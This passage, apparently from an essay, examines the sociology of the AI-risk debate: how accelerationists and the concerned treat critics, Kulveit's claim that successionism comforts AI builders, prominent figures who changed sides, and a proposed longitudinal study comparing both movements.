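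Researchers found that Andreessen treats caution as irrational or ideological, and links critics with Luddites, communism and stories such as *Frankenstein*. Yudkowsky's institute also criticizes outsiders harshly, but it criticizes how they work, complaining that AI companies and the research community are not tackling AI risk seriously. Andreessen's attack goes further, because a reader who accepts it has no reason to listen to the critics.

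Oldenburg and Papyshev used one text from each group, and had to use a single investor to represent accelerationism because it has few formal organisations. Their contrast therefore describes only those texts, and a different choice could have changed it, since Buterin's essays treat opponents generously and some of the concerned do not. In the comments on Jan Kulveit's *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, a concerned reader spent an hour drafting slogans against people who would let AI replace humanity, including "AI Replacement is Literally Fascism". The reader then felt bad about making ammunition, and another warned that catchy slogans polarise people.

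### Whether successionism is a comfort

Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, argues that successionism spreads because it relieves distress, whether or not it is true. Nearly everyone wants to be the hero of their own story, but many people who build AI know the argument that it could be disastrous. Other sources of discomfort he lists are sadness at becoming obsolete, dread of extinction, fear of being on the wrong side of history, and a lifelong belief that progress is good. He expects that as people combine and pass on ideas, the ones that remove this tension will catch on. Successionism removes it by casting the builder as a hero, the outcome as inevitable and the future as good.

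He offers no data, so this is conjecture, and the psychology it relies on is less well established than it sounds. The large 2024 replication found that arguing for a view shifts people's opinions, but didn't confirm Festinger's explanation of why. Some successionists may also never have felt the distress, because they have always assumed that progress is good.

The argument also fits too many beliefs. Kulveit himself says that people in the industry can ease the same discomfort by thinking that the good guys should build AI first, or that safety researchers need to be close to the work. Concerned people who work at AI companies often give these justifications. One could just as easily invent reasons why extreme pessimism is comforting. If disaster is nearly certain, further bad news hardly hurts, nobody can blame you for failing to prevent it, and you are one of the few who understood.

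Kulveit makes one testable claim, that the tension grows the closer people are to building advanced AI. If so, successionism should be more common among engineers at the leading companies than among engineers elsewhere who know the same arguments. The little evidence available comes from the journalist Jasmine Sun, who attends the industry's parties and interviews its researchers off the record. In the interview that Qureshi introduced, Sun says she has encountered the view inside AI companies but doubts that it is "the majority belief or common belief" there. Her observation can't confirm or refute Kulveit's prediction without a figure for engineers elsewhere.

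### People who changed sides

Some prominent people have switched sides on AI, which would be rare if group loyalty decided what people believe about it. Yudkowsky was an accelerationist before he became the best-known pessimist. Hinton spent decades developing neural networks and never belonged to the community that Ahmed and colleagues describe, but in May 2023 he left Google so that he could speak freely about the danger. Bengio, who had also built his career outside that community, began warning about AI that spring. Both had grown alarmed at how fast the systems were improving.

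Converts from outside are better evidence than lifelong members because no campus group recruited them. They aren't fully independent, since they are old colleagues who reacted to the same systems within weeks of each other. But their case is unusual in including a comparable person who wasn't persuaded. LeCun shared their prize, saw the same systems and heard the same arguments, but thinks they are wrong. Hinton doesn't claim that his expertise settles the matter. According to Fisher and Severini, he attributes the difference between optimists and pessimists to temperament, and says he worries partly because he is "mildly depressed".

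People have moved the other way too. Turner became more optimistic after re-examining the classic arguments, though he still worries that governments will misuse AI and that a few people will use it to gather power. *Why I no longer find rationalist AI safety arguments* describes about a decade of believing that AI was humanity's greatest threat, a view adopted "almost by default" after reading *Superintelligence*. David Deutsch's work on knowledge and creativity then persuaded the writer that the standard case is mistaken. The account supports Ahmed's picture of how people join. It also suggests that people who leave a movement may still rely on an admired author, since Deutsch is one of the patron saints in Andreessen's manifesto.

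The last two cases are also relevant to the charge that the concerned are a cult, because both writers published their reasons on forums that the concerned run and read. Critics replied to Turner with arguments, sometimes irritably, and the forum's members kept debating him.

These cases can't show which side loses more people, or why, because famous converts get attention and people who quietly lose interest don't write essays about it. The only counts come from small groups. In the adversarial collaboration, six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but none switched sides. Among Pérez-Urbina's seven authors, most grew more enthusiastic as the industry grew richer. The two counts measure different things, so they can't show which movement's members are more willing to change their minds.

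### A study that would compare them

Few studies have examined both techno-optimists and the concerned using the same method. Ahmed and colleagues studied only the concerned, Pérez-Urbina studied only executives and investors, and Oldenburg and Papyshev compared single documents. The adversarial collaboration studied both the concerned and sceptics, but most of the sceptics were not techno-optimists.

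A better study would start with people who had joined neither movement. Researchers could recruit students as they signed up for an accelerationist event or an introductory AI safety course, along with classmates who looked at the same material but didn't sign up. They would ask all of them how large they thought the risk was, what they hoped was true, and who their friends and employers were. They would repeat the questions every six months for several years, including with anyone who left a movement. As in Kandel's work on teenage friendships, this would separate people who joined because they already agreed from those who came to agree after joining.

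The same people could take part in three experiments:

- **Weighing evidence.** Everyone reads about one safety test of an AI system, but chance decides whether the result is alarming or reassuring. Some people judge the test's method before they learn the result, which gives a standard for the rest. Because the researchers already know each person's earlier estimate, they can work out how far a reasonable person would have moved.
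- **Deference.** Everyone reads the same argument, attributed at random to a hero of their movement, to an opponent or to nobody. The difference in how convincing they find it measures the pull of the name.
- **Silence.** Half the participants see four harmless statements and report only how many are true of them. The others see the same four plus "I have kept quiet about a disagreement with people in my movement." If the averages are 1.8 and 2.1, about 30 per cent have kept quiet, and no individual has had to admit it.

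Researchers from both camps should design the study together and publish their predictions in advance. They could also fix Pérez-Urbina's method by scoring texts from both movements. The scoring would give credit for stating an opponent's best argument fairly and wouldn't penalise a sound reply.

Finding enough techno-optimists would be the hardest part of the study. The concerned have courses, fellowships and conferences with attendance lists, whereas many accelerationists belong at most to a group chat. Volunteers from either side might also be unusually open-minded, so the study would probably understate how closed both movements are.
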